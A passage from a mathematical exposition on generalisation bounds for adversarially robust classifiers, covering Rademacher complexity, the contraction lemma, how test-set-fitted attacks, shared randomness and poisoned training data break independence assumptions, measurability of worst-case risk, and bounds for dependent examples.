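Replacing one clean example changes one of the n losses for each pair, by at most 1. Every gap moves by at most 1/n, so the largest does too, and the other steps go through as before. The relevant class is now G_fix, which contains one function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(h(t(x)), y) for each pair. For every h and t, the expected loss is at most the average loss on the sample plus the margin. That average is at most the empirical fixed-transformation risk, so

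$$R_{\text{fix}}(h)\le\hat R_{\text{fix}}(h)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(G_{\text{fix}})+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the same risk, Montasser and colleagues measure the size of the combined class of classifiers and transformations by its VC dimension.

As in the finite case, we only need to pair each classifier h with its own worst transformation t_h. The resulting class has one function per classifier, and its complexity is no larger than that of G_fix. But t_h depends on the unknown distribution, so we cannot compute this complexity from the sample. The second final form therefore uses all pairs of classifiers and transformations.

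### The standard adversarial statement

Yin and colleagues state the bound for losses between 0 and B. Their Theorem 1 is for ordinary losses. Their Corollary 1, the adversarial version, follows immediately, because the largest of several losses between 0 and B is still between 0 and B. In the notation used here, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

$$R_{\text{ex}}(h)\le\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h)+2B\,\mathfrak{R}_S(G)+3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

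For B = 1 this is the second final form. For other values, the B in front of the complexity should not be there. To check this, divide every loss by B, so that the losses lie between 0 and 1. Both risks and the complexity shrink by the same factor, and the second final form gives

$$\frac{R_{\text{ex}}(h)}{B}\le\frac{\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h)}{B}+\frac{2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(G)}{B}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

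Multiplying by B leaves 2𝔑_S(G) without any factor and puts B only on the last term.

The printed bound is true but looser than it needs to be when B is greater than 1, and it can be false when B is less than 1. Suppose that T contains only the transformation that leaves inputs alone, that no two sampled inputs ever coincide, and that a mistake has a loss of B. For every finite set of points, let H contain a classifier that is right on those points and wrong everywhere else. Then for every sample, some classifier has an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk of B. The class can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, so the classifier that best matches a set of random signs has a loss of B at each plus and 0 at each minus. The complexity is therefore B/2, and twice the complexity is B, which equals the gap. With the extra factor of B, the term is B², which for B = 1/2 is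 half of the gap, however large the sample. The example also shows that no coefficient smaller than 2 would work for every class.

The extra factor does not affect the bounds that Yin and colleagues go on to prove for multi-class classifiers and neural networks, because those use a loss between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) both restate the result with the range multiplying only the last term. The second paper applies it to worst-case squared losses between 0 and 4, for which the extra factor would have quadrupled the complexity term.

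Yin and colleagues also point out that the complexity is a lower bound on the largest gap, up to constant factors. A large complexity therefore reflects a failure of uniform convergence rather than a weakness of the proof. This lower bound needs a correction of order 1/√n, because a class of constant losses has no gap but a small positive complexity.

### What the finite case costs by this route

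A finite class shows how much the longer proof gives away. Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of a finite set A of vectors in n dimensions. If none of them is longer than r, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max_{a\in A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i a_i\Big]\le\frac{r\sqrt{2\log|A|}}{n}$$

To prove it, let M be the maximum of Σᵢσᵢaᵢ over the vectors a in A, and take any λ > 0. Then exp(λ𝔼[M]) ≤ 𝔼[exp(λM)] ≤ Σₐ 𝔼[exp(λΣᵢσᵢaᵢ)]. Because the signs are independent, each expectation in the last sum factorises, as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, and is at most exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives 𝔼[M] ≤ log|A|/λ + λr²/2, and the best choice of λ gives 𝔼[M] ≤ r√(2 log|A|). Replacing the maximum with a sum over all the vectors has the same role here as the union bound had earlier.

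On a given sample, each classifier in a finite class H produces one vector of n worst-case losses. The losses lie between 0 and 1, so the vector's length is at most √n and the complexity is at most √(2 log|H|/n). With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, this is 0.037. The first final form then gives a margin of 2 × 0.037 + 0.012, or 0.087, at δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound gave 0.022. Both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the McDiarmid proof needs about 15 times as many examples to give the same margin.

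The difference has three causes, which the following table removes one at a time.

| Proof | Margin for 1,000 classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ghost sample and Massart's lemma | 0.087 |
| The same, after subtracting 1/2 from every loss | 0.049 |
| Massart's calculation applied directly to the gaps | 0.031 |
| Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound | 0.022 |

The bound is looser than necessary, first, because it measures the vectors of losses from the origin rather than from the point whose coordinates are all 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the random signs average to zero, but halves the greatest possible length of the vectors. For the ordinary 0–1 loss, *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gets the same saving by showing that the losses have half the complexity of the classifiers' outputs, written as +1 and −1. That argument covers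 only predictions on clean inputs, whereas subtracting 1/2 also works for worst-case losses.

The ghost sample accounts for the next part, because Step 4 compares two random samples and then bounds each separately, which doubles the complexity term. A finite class doesn't need a ghost sample. Each gap is already an average of independent numbers with mean zero, so Massart's calculation bounds the expected maximum of the gaps by √(log|H|/(2n)), or 0.019.

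The remaining difference between the bounds arises because the McDiarmid proof adds two square roots, the expected gap of 0.019 and the margin of 0.012, which gives 0.031. The union bound adds log|H| and log(1/δ) under one square root, which gives √(0.019² + 0.012²) ≈ 0.022.

### What the longer route buys

In return, H can be infinite. Take the thresholds on a line again, with +1 to the right of the cut-off, and let the adversary shift each input by up to some distance r. As the cut-off moves from left to right, the worst-case 0–1 loss on each example changes only once. If the label is +1, the loss goes from 0 to 1 at x − r, and if the label is −1, it goes from 1 to 0 at x + r. So although there are infinitely many cut-offs, they produce at most n + 1 different vectors of losses on any sample of n examples. With 10,000 examples, Massart's lemma (with 1/2 subtracted from each loss) and the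 first final form give a margin of 0.055.

The second final form also adapts to the data. Suppose the inputs come from a crude sensor, and the sample contains only ten distinct readings. With two possible labels, the losses can change at no more than 20 cut-offs, so there are at most 21 different loss vectors. The margin is then 0.065, compared with 0.084 if we know only that there are at most 10,001.

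Computing the sample complexity exactly is usually harder than counting vectors on a line. It requires finding, for each set of random signs, the classifier that matches them best, with high worst-case losses on the examples with a plus and low ones on those with a minus. For ordinary losses, the textbook chapter notes that this amounts to minimising an empirical risk, which is computationally hard for some classes. One random set of signs is enough for a good estimate, because after subtracting 1/2 from each loss, flipping one sign changes the best match by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. But if the search misses the true maximum, it underestimates the complexity, and the resulting bound may be false.

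Rademacher complexity also helps with mixtures of classifiers, because it avoids the averages of a few classifiers that lead to the 1/ε⁴ in the sample size of Feige and colleagues. If the transformation of each input is fixed, the loss of a mixture is a weighted average of its members' losses. A weighted average never matches the random signs better than its best member does, so mixing does not increase the complexity.

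If the adversary instead picks the worst of m corruptions of each input, the loss is a maximum of m such averages. More and colleagues prove that the complexity of a class of maxima of two functions is at most the sum of the two classes' complexities, and repeating the argument extends this to m functions. For a mixture of 1,000 classifiers with two corruptions per input, this gives a margin of 0.05 at δ = 0.05 with about 30,000 examples, while the formula of Feige and colleagues gives 1.6 million. The sum grows in proportion to m, so the number of examples grows as m². The improved bound of Attias and colleagues, already present in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (2018), also uses the complexity of such maxima, but its sample size grows only as m log m.

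### From losses to scores

Most classifiers with two classes compute a real-valued score f(x) and output its sign. With labels +1 and −1, the product y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and its size shows by how much. It is often easier to bound the complexity of the scores than that of the losses. The contraction lemma connects the two. Let φ be a function of one number whose slope is at most L, meaning that |φ(u) − φ(v)| ≤ L|u − v| for all u and v. Then for any class F of real-valued functions,

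$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\{\varphi\circ f:f\in F\})\le L\,\mathfrak{R}_S(F)$$

We replace φ one example at a time. Averaging over the first sign gives a supremum over two functions f and f′, in which the first example contributes φ(f(z₁)) − φ(f′(z₁)). This difference is at most L|f(z₁) − f′(z₁)|. Swapping f and f′ leaves the rest of the supremum unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value, which gives the original expression with Lf(z₁) in place of φ(f(z₁)). Repeating this for the other signs completes the proof. The same argument works even if φ differs between examples.

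The 0–1 loss is discontinuous, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Yin and colleagues use the ramp loss, which is 1 when the signed score y f(x) is at most 0, falls linearly to 0 at a chosen γ > 0, and stays at 0 beyond it. The ramp loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, and its slope is at most 1/γ in absolute value.

The lemma does not apply directly to worst-case losses, because it requires each example's loss to depend only on the score for that example, and the worst-case loss depends on the scores of all the transformed versions. Suppose every input in the sample is 0, the classifiers are f(x) = wx with w between −1 and 1, and the adversary can shift each input by up to 1. The clean scores are all 0, so their complexity is 0. The worst signed score is −|w|, which differs between classifiers, and with 10,000 examples the complexity of these worst scores is about 0.004. The worst-case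 losses can vary with w in the same way, but applying the lemma to the clean scores would give them a complexity of 0.

The remedy is to move the maximum inside the loss first. The ramp loss never increases as the signed score rises, so the adversary maximises the loss by minimising the signed score:

$$\sup_{t\in T}\varphi\big(y f(t(x))\big)=\varphi\Big(\inf_{t\in T}y f(t(x))\Big)$$

Each example now has a single number, its worst signed score, and the contraction lemma applies to the class F̃ of worst signed scores. For a γ chosen before seeing the sample, the second final form shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true worst-case error of every classifier is at most

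$$\frac{\#\{i:\inf_{t\in T} y_i f(t(x_i))\le\gamma\}}{n}+\frac2\gamma\,\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term is the fraction of examples that the adversary can push to a signed score of γ or below. Raising γ increases this fraction but reduces the complexity term.

Khim and Loh (2018) use the same step in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. They treat the worst score as the output of a transformed classifier. This classifier's ordinary risk equals the original classifier's worst-case risk, so bounds for ordinary risk apply.

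Squared error needs more care, because it rises whether the prediction is too high or too low. More and colleagues note that the worst squared error is the larger of the errors at the highest and lowest predictions the adversary can cause. They bound the complexity of this maximum by the sum of two complexities and apply the contraction lemma to each. Khim and Loh also split regression losses into two parts, which doubles the complexity term. In their bound for the rth power of the error, capped at Bʳ, the contraction lemma multiplies the complexity term by the loss's steepest slope, rBʳ⁻¹, and McDiarmid's inequality multiplies the confidence term by the loss's range, Bʳ.

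With more than two classes, a classifier outputs one score per class, so the lemma again does not apply directly. *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the lemma's standard form covers only real-valued functions, and proves versions for vectors. Yin and colleagues instead reduce the scores to one number, the score of the correct class minus the highest of the others, and apply the ramp loss to that.

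After moving the maximum inside the loss, we still have to bound the complexity of the worst signed scores. The worst score has a formula for linear classifiers but not for deep networks, and Xiao and colleagues explain why the usual proofs fail for deep networks. Those proofs handle one layer at a time and treat the inputs to each layer as fixed once they have dealt with the earlier layers. But the adversary's choice of input depends on all the layers at once, so the worst input for the first four layers of a five-layer network is generally not the worst for the whole network.

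Xiao and colleagues get around this by comparing two networks on a single input. For any two networks and any clean example, there is a permitted input on which the ordinary losses differ by at least as much as the worst-case losses do. The worst input for the network with the larger worst-case loss has this property, because the other network's loss on it cannot exceed its own worst-case loss. Two networks with similar weights have similar losses on every permitted input, and therefore similar worst-case losses. Xiao and colleagues can then bound the complexity using the norms of the weight matrices, without computing the worst input.

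## Which independence the proofs use

The only independence either proof needs is among the n clean examples, so the adversary's choices for different examples may depend on one another.

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality in UC San Diego's *MATH 281C*, a course in mathematical statistics, uses independence only to split an expectation into one factor per variable, for a positive number λ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n(X_i-\mathbb{E}X_i)\Big)\Big]=\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda(X_i-\mathbb{E}X_i))\big]$$

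If the variables are dependent, the product can be much smaller than the expectation on the left. For ten independent fair coin flips scored 0 or 1, with λ = 1, both are about 3.3. If all ten scores are copies of a single flip, the product is still about 3.3, but the expectation is about 74.

In the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, each revision of the forecast has mean zero given the earlier variables, even if the variables are dependent. Independence is needed to limit the size of each revision, because it ensures that learning Xᵢ changes the forecast only through the i-th argument of f, and not by giving information about later variables. Hsu uses independence at the step that replaces the later variables with independent copies. If ten scores are all copies of one coin flip, the first score moves the forecast of their average from 1/2 to 0 or 1. That revision has a range of 1, but the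 proof needs a range of at most 1/10.

The union bound holds for any events, dependent or not. The ghost-sample step swaps zᵢ with zᵢ′ separately for each i, so it needs independent pairs, which independent clean examples provide. The random signs in Massart's lemma and the contraction lemma are independent coin flips that we add. These proofs do not apply as they stand if the clean examples are dependent, or if a tester counts several transformed copies of one example as separate examples.

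### Examples from different distributions

Independent examples need not have the same distribution. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of the 1963 paper, assumes only that the summands are independent and have limited ranges. Suppose the i-th clean example comes from its own distribution Dᵢ. Both proofs still work, with each ghost example zᵢ′ drawn from the same Dᵢ, but they now bound an average risk:

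$$\bar R_{\text{ex}}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[g_h(x,y)\big]$$

Identical distribution matters only because it makes this average equal to R_ex(h). The CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes. If we treat the pictures within each class as independent draws, the bound applies to a source in which all ten classes are equally common. The risk could be much higher or lower for a user whose pictures are mostly of ships, and a larger test set with the same class proportions would not reveal the difference.

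A tester who knows the mix of future inputs can reweight the losses to match it. Suppose 5,000 pictures come from a daytime camera and 5,000 from a night camera, but 90% of future pictures will be taken by day. If the daytime losses get a total weight of 0.9 and the night losses 0.1, the expected value of the weighted average equals the future risk. Hoeffding's inequality allows a different range for each term, so it still applies, but the margin at δ = 0.05 rises from 0.012 to 0.016.

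For the fixed-transformation risk, the corresponding quantity is the largest average risk that a single transformation can produce across all the distributions. It can be lower than the average of the separate worst-case risks, because the adversary can't choose a different transformation for each distribution.

### Adversarial examples against a trained classifier

Suppose we train ĥ on n clean examples and then search for the worst version of each against ĥ. These adversarial examples can be dependent, because replacing one clean example can change ĥ and therefore the worst versions of all the others. The n losses of ĥ are then dependent too, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them.

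The proofs avoid this problem by never applying the inequality to the losses of ĥ alone. The worst-case losses can be arranged in a table with one row for every classifier in H and one column for every clean example. The cell for h and (xᵢ, yᵢ) contains g_h(xᵢ, yᵢ), which depends only on h, T and that example. The function g_h is the same whatever sample we draw, so the entries within each row are independent.

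Training uses the whole table to choose the row for ĥ. This makes ĥ depend on the sample, but a uniform bound covers every row, so it still holds for the chosen one. Computing adversarial examples against ĥ only reads the entries in that row, so it adds no further dependence.

For a fixed classifier, the adversary could even choose every move before anyone draws the sample. Pydi and Jog (2022) prove this in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* for the 0–1 loss with two classes and an adversary who can move each input by up to a given distance. One map per label is enough to produce an error wherever one is possible.

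Yin and colleagues assume that the learner receives uncorrupted examples and that the adversary sees the classifier only after training. An attacker who tampers with the training sample violates this assumption, but adversarial training satisfies it because the learner computes the altered inputs from an uncorrupted sample.

### Random attacks

Many attacks use random numbers, for example to choose which rotations to try. If an attack draws fresh random numbers Uᵢ for each example, independently of everything else, the triples (xᵢ, yᵢ, Uᵢ) are independent. The loss of a fixed classifier is a function of one triple, so both inequalities apply. They bound the expected loss under the random attack, and this expected loss is at most R_ex(h). The uniform bounds also hold with triples in place of clean examples.

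If all the examples share one random draw, their errors can be dependent. Suppose a classifier fails on every picture tilted left and on none tilted right, and the tester flips one coin to choose the tilt for the whole test set. The expected error is 1/2, but the measured error is always 0 or 1, however many pictures there are. McDiarmid's inequality remains true if we count the coin flip as an extra argument, but changing its result can change the measured error by 1. The margin at δ = 0.05 is therefore about 1.2, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

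Given the coin's result, the losses are independent again, and the usual margin applies to the risk under that tilt. To estimate the risk averaged over draws, the tester needs many draws. If the tester applies each of 100 independent draws to all 10,000 pictures, using Hoeffding's inequality once for the pictures and once for the draws gives a total margin of 0.15, almost all of which comes from having only 100 draws.

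This problem arises only when a program uses the same random numbers to transform every picture. Fixing the random number generator's seed at the start of the program does not usually cause it, because the generator still produces different numbers for each picture.

### Attacks fitted to the test set

Suppose a tester optimises one adversarial patch against a fixed classifier on a batch of 10,000 pictures. Every picture influences the patch, so the losses under it are dependent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to their average. If the search finds the patch with the highest average loss on the batch, that average is the empirical fixed-transformation risk, and the upper bound from McDiarmid's inequality applies with its margin of 0.012. The bound also covers the true risk of the patch found, which cannot exceed the highest true risk of any patch.

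Like the worst-looking cyclic shift in the earlier example with random bits, the patch may do more damage on this batch than on new pictures, and with a rich set of patches the difference could be large. To claim that a patch fools at least a certain share of new pictures, the tester needs either a fresh batch or a margin that covers every patch. Montasser and colleagues provide such a margin, because their guarantee holds for every pair of a classifier and a transformation. If the search may miss the worst patch, the tester needs a fresh batch or such a margin even for an upper bound on the risk of the patch it finds.

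Repeated tuning of an attack is harder to correct for. A tester might change the step size or the number of restarts after each run and keep whatever raises the error. Neither inequality applies directly to the final score. Changing one picture can reverse a comparison between two settings and alter the rest of the tuning, so the score may change by much more than 1/n.

If the tester chooses 50 settings in advance, a union bound gives a margin of 0.019 with 10,000 pictures. When each setting depends on earlier scores, the union bound has to cover every setting the tester could have reached. The number of errors can take 10,001 values, so each run can lead to up to 10,001 different next settings. Over 50 runs this gives about 10,001⁴⁹ possible attacks and a margin of 0.15. If the tester learns only whether each new attack beat the best so far, there are fewer than 2⁵⁰ possibilities and the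 margin is 0.043. If the tester sees which pictures resisted the attack, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and the margin is 0.59 after a single look.

A fresh test set brings the margin back to 0.012. Alternatively, the tester can use each example only once, choosing the attack on the i-th example from the results on earlier ones. The losses are then dependent, but given the past, the expected value of each loss is the true risk under the current attack. A version of Hoeffding's inequality, proved in material from UC San Diego, allows each term to depend on earlier ones as long as its deviation has mean zero given the past. With 10,000 examples, the average true risk under the attacks used is at most 0.012 above the average observed loss.

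Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use the same idea to analyse a learning algorithm. They train a scoring function on the first t examples and test it on the next one, for a range of values of t.

A generator is a neural network that takes an input and produces an altered version of it. If a tester trains one on the sample to raise a classifier's loss, the generator may learn changes that work only on those pictures. This is a problem if the tester uses the generator's losses in the bound, but not if the tester uses the true worst-case losses, which are at least as large as the losses under any permitted alteration. The direct fix is to treat every possible generator as a transformation in T. A generator with only 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each has up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ settings, and the union bound then gives a margin of 0.53 for 10,000 examples.

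Splitting the sample works much better. If the tester trains the generator on half of the examples and measures the loss on the other 5,000, the margin is 0.017. Given the first half, the generator is fixed and the examples in the second half are still independent. Hanneke and Shaeiri also split their sample, but they use the held-out block to choose a threshold for their averaged scores. The threshold therefore depends on that block, so they need a bound that holds for all thresholds at once.

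Evaluators can also create dependence within a test by reusing examples. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) studies losses on groups of examples drawn from a shared pool. It bounds the risk using U-statistics, which are averages over many overlapping groups.

### A budget shared across examples

Suppose an attacker can alter only k of the n examples, perhaps because each alteration costs money. The attacker chooses the k examples where an alteration raises the loss the most. For a fixed classifier h, the average loss after the attack is

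$$f(S)=\max_{|A|\le k}\ \frac1n\Big[\sum_{i\in A}g_h(x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin A}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)\Big]$$

where A is the set of altered examples. Whether the attacker alters one example depends on how vulnerable the others are, so f is not a sum of independent terms and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. McDiarmid's does. For any given A, replacing one clean example changes the average by at most 1/n, so the maximum over A also changes by at most 1/n. Devroye recommends the inequality for exactly such cases, in which a complicated function of independent variables is not very sensitive to any one of them.

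The result is a bound on 𝔼[f(S)], the expected average loss on a new batch of n examples when the attacker can again alter k of them. This expectation is generally smaller than R_ex(h), the expected loss when the attacker can alter every example.

With the 0–1 loss, the attacker turns correct predictions into errors until either the budget or the supply of vulnerable examples runs out. If R̂(h) is the ordinary error on the sample, and the attacker may also leave inputs alone, then

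$$f(S)=\min\big(\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h),\ \hat R(h)+k/n\big)$$

The CIFAR-10 network described at the start had an ordinary error of 7.4% and an error of 97.2% under the full grid search. An attacker who could alter only 500 of the 10,000 test pictures would raise its error to 12.4%. By McDiarmid's inequality, with 95% confidence, the expected error on a new batch of 10,000 pictures is at most 13.6% if the attacker can again alter only 500.

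For a finite class, a union bound extends this to every classifier. For an infinite class, the largest gap still changes by at most 1/n, but the ghost-sample step fails because it swaps individual terms of an average, and f is not an average. With the 0–1 loss, we can avoid this problem because the expected value of f is at most R_ex(h) and also at most the ordinary risk plus k/n. We apply one uniform bound to the worst-case losses and another to the ordinary losses, then take the smaller result.

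### Poisoned training data

An attacker who changes the training data can break the independence of the examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of such an attacker. In the malicious model, each example independently falls under the attacker's control with probability η. In the nasty model, the attacker sees all n examples first and then chooses which ones to corrupt. The number of corrupted examples is random, with a mean of ηn.

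Neither inequality applies to the corrupted sample, because an altered example can depend on all the others. A simple correction is available, however, if we know that the attacker altered at most a fraction η of the examples. Let S be the original sample and S′ the corrupted one. At most ηn terms differ, and each is between 0 and 1, so the empirical risk of every classifier changes by at most η. This is true however the attacker chose the changes. A uniform bound with margin ε on the original sample therefore gives

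$$R_{\text{ex}}(h)\le\hat R_{\text{ex},S'}(h)+\eta+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }h\in H$$

The same correction works for the fixed-transformation risk. With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and η = 0.02, the margin rises from 0.022 to 0.042. More data reduces ε but not η. A bound that uses the Rademacher complexity of the sample needs a larger correction, of at most 3η, because the complexity can also change by up to η and has a factor of 2 in the bound.

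Suppose that, for every classifier in H, the empirical risk on the clean sample is within ε of the true risk. If ĥ minimises the empirical risk on the corrupted sample, its true risk is then at most 2η + 2ε above the best in H, because the corruption can lower ĥ's empirical risk by up to η and raise the best classifier's by up to η. In the nasty model, the altered fraction can exceed η by chance. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.02, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this fraction below about 0.032 with 95% confidence, so the correction should use 0.032 instead of η.

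For ordinary classification errors, Blanc and colleagues note that a learner with unlimited computing time can reach an error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise by choosing the classifier that agrees with the most examples. The difference between the two noise models matters for learners that must run in a reasonable time. Nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise if the learner has to succeed for every input distribution, but under a standard cryptographic assumption it can be much harder when the distribution is known and fixed.

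Setting aside some of the data for testing doesn't necessarily help. Blanc and colleagues point out that a nasty attacker sees the whole data set, so changes to the training part can depend on the held-out part. The attacker could, for example, steer training towards a classifier that does well on the held-out examples and badly elsewhere. An attacker who knows the split can also concentrate the changes in the held-out part. If 2% of 10,000 examples are altered and 1,000 are held out, all 200 changes could fall there, corrupting 20% of the held-out examples. A test set that the attacker never saw and could not change avoids both problems.

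### Measurability

The per-example risk is an expectation, so the worst-case loss g_h has to be measurable. This means that for every number c, the set of clean examples with a worst-case loss above c has a well-defined probability. If the loss under each transformation is measurable, g_h can fail to be measurable only when T is uncountable.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a counterexample. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, and the classifier changes its answer at 1. Let M be a set of points between 0 and 1 so irregular that it has no well-defined length. The adversary may move each point x in M to x + 1, but can't move any other input.

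We can describe this adversary with one transformation for each point m in M, which moves m to m + 1 and leaves everything else alone. If the classifier is right on all clean inputs, each transformation causes an error at only one point, which has probability zero, so the fixed-transformation risk is 0. An adversary who sees the input first can cause an error exactly when the input lies in M, so the per-example risk would be the probability of M, which is undefined.

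Practical attacks do not use such sets, but moving an input by up to a fixed distance can also cause problems. Probability theory usually starts with the Borel sets, which we build from open sets by complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that a classifier's errors can form a Borel set while the inputs within a given distance of an error do not. They also report that some theoretical work contains incorrect proofs because it neglected such issues.

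The solution is to assign probabilities to more sets. A set is universally measurable if every probability distribution on the Borel sets assigns it a probability once all subsets of probability-zero sets are also given probability zero. Pydi and Jog prove that the inputs within a given distance of a Borel set form a universally measurable set. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) shows that in Euclidean space this still holds if the original set is only universally measurable. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extend the result from sets to functions, and so to general losses. The worst-case risk of any Borel measurable classifier is therefore well defined for pixel changes of limited size.

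*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that mixtures of classifiers also satisfy the condition if the loss is upper semi-continuous, meaning that its value at a point may jump above the values nearby but not below them. Another option is to let the adversary move inputs by strictly less than the given distance. The inputs that the adversary can turn into errors then form a union of open balls, which is an open set and so has a probability.

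A trained classifier depends on the sample, so it needs a slightly stronger measurability condition. Hanneke and Shaeiri assume that its worst-case loss is jointly measurable in the sample and the new input. They point out that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee this. Their proof needs the condition only for the classifiers and scores that their algorithm constructs.

In the following table, "valid" means that the inequality applies directly to the measured average loss. Each entry assumes a classifier fixed in advance unless otherwise noted in its row.

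| Case | Hoeffding valid? | McDiarmid valid? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent examples with different distributions | Yes, for the average risk | Yes, for the average risk | Reweight the losses to match the target |
| Worst-case losses of a trained classifier | No, but valid for each h separately | Yes, for the largest gap over H | Uniform bound over H |
| Fresh randomness for each example | Yes | Yes | None needed |
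| One random draw shared by all examples | Only for the risk given that draw | Only for the risk given that draw | Many independent draws |
| Worst universal patch for the evaluation batch | No | Yes, for an upper bound on the risk | For a lower bound, a fresh batch or a margin covering all patches |
| Attacker who can alter k of n examples | No | Yes, for the expected loss on a new batch with the same budget | For infinite classes with 0–1 loss, bound ordinary and worst-case risks separately |
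| Attack tuned repeatedly on the test set | No | No | Fresh test set, or a union bound over all reachable attacks |
| Generator trained on the same sample | No | No | Separate test data, or a margin covering all generators |
| Training data poisoned by someone who saw all of it | No | No | Add η to a uniform bound for the original sample |
| Worst-case loss not measurable | No | No | Countable T, or changes of limited size with universal measurability |

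## Bounds when the examples are dependent

Suppose a tester has 1,000 independent pictures, makes 100 randomly rotated copies of each, and measures the error of one fixed classifier on all 100,000 copies. Treating the copies as independent examples would give a margin of 0.0039 at δ = 0.05, which is a tenth of the correct margin.

Averaging the losses within each original gives 1,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1, one per original, so the margin is the usual one for 1,000 examples, 0.039. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent examples that would give the same bound, is 1,000.

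The smaller margin, 0.0039, can be far too small. If the classifier gets half of the pictures wrong at every angle and the other half right at every angle, the 100,000 losses carry no more information than 1,000 coin flips. The measured error then has a standard deviation of 0.016, and it falls below the true error by more than that margin about 40% of the time, rather than at most 5%. Extra copies improve the estimate of the classifier's error on each picture under rotation, but they do not reduce the differences between pictures.

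The tester can also take the maximum within each original instead of the average. The same margin then applies to the risk under the worst of 100 random rotations.

### Random perturbations and majority votes

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) prove bounds of both kinds in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the learner fixes a distribution P over classifiers before seeing the sample and chooses another, Q, afterwards. The margin grows with the distance between P and Q. Here the classifiers vote on each input, weighted by Q.

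Their averaged risk is the probability that the vote misclassifies an input after one random perturbation. Their averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of k random perturbations causes an error. The averaged-max risk equals the averaged risk when k = 1, never falls as k grows, and never exceeds the per-example worst-case risk. Suppose the vote misclassifies each picture at exactly one of 100 equally likely angles. The averaged risk is then 0.01, the averaged-max risk for k = 100 is 0.63, and the per-example worst-case risk is 1.

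For the averaged risk, the proof replaces the 0–1 loss with a linear one, (1 − ys)/2, where s is the vote's average score, between −1 and 1. The true error of the vote is at most twice its expected linear loss. With n originals and k perturbations of each, Theorem 6 of Viallard and colleagues bounds the expected linear loss by its average on the sample plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{n+1}{\delta}\right]}$$

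KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when Q = P and grows as Q moves away from P. The number of perturbations does not appear in the bound, which Viallard and colleagues call surprising. Their proof uses a theorem from *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2009). For N dependent examples, the theorem replaces the sample size with N/χ_f, where χ_f measures dependence and is defined in the next part. Here the N = nk perturbed examples have χ_f = k, so k cancels and the sample size becomes n.

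Averaging the losses within each original gives the result more directly, because the averages are independent. It also allows a slightly tighter PAC-Bayes bound for independent losses, which has 2√n in place of n + 1. For 1,000 originals, δ = 0.05 and Q = P, this reduces the margin from 0.070 to 0.060.

The chromatic theorem does not cover the averaged-max risk, because a maximum over perturbations is not a sum of separate terms. Theorem 7 of Viallard and colleagues instead takes each voter's worst loss on each original. For a given voter these maxima are independent, so the ordinary bound applies, again with n in the denominator. The bound is loose when the voters have different weaknesses, because it gives each voter its own worst perturbation, while a real attacker has to choose one for the whole vote. A second version takes less computation but is looser still. It uses the worst perturbation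 for the vote and adds a penalty for how much the voters disagree about which perturbation is worst.

Both theorems require the distribution of perturbations to be fixed in advance. Viallard and colleagues therefore generate perturbations by attacking the vote weighted by P. An attack on the trained vote could raise the risk above the bound. If the learner uses the sample to choose P from 20 candidates, a union bound adds log 20, or about 3, inside the square brackets.

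### Dependency graphs

Copies fall into separate groups, one for each original, but groups of dependent examples can also overlap. Suppose a tester scores a face-matching model on every pair of 1,000 independent photographs. Pairs that share a photograph are dependent, and chains of shared photographs link all 499,500 pairs.

A dependency graph has one vertex for each example, and enough edges that any two groups of examples with no edge between them are independent. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, survey generalisation bounds that use such graphs. They argue that in practice it is often much easier to tell whether two examples are dependent than to measure how strongly.

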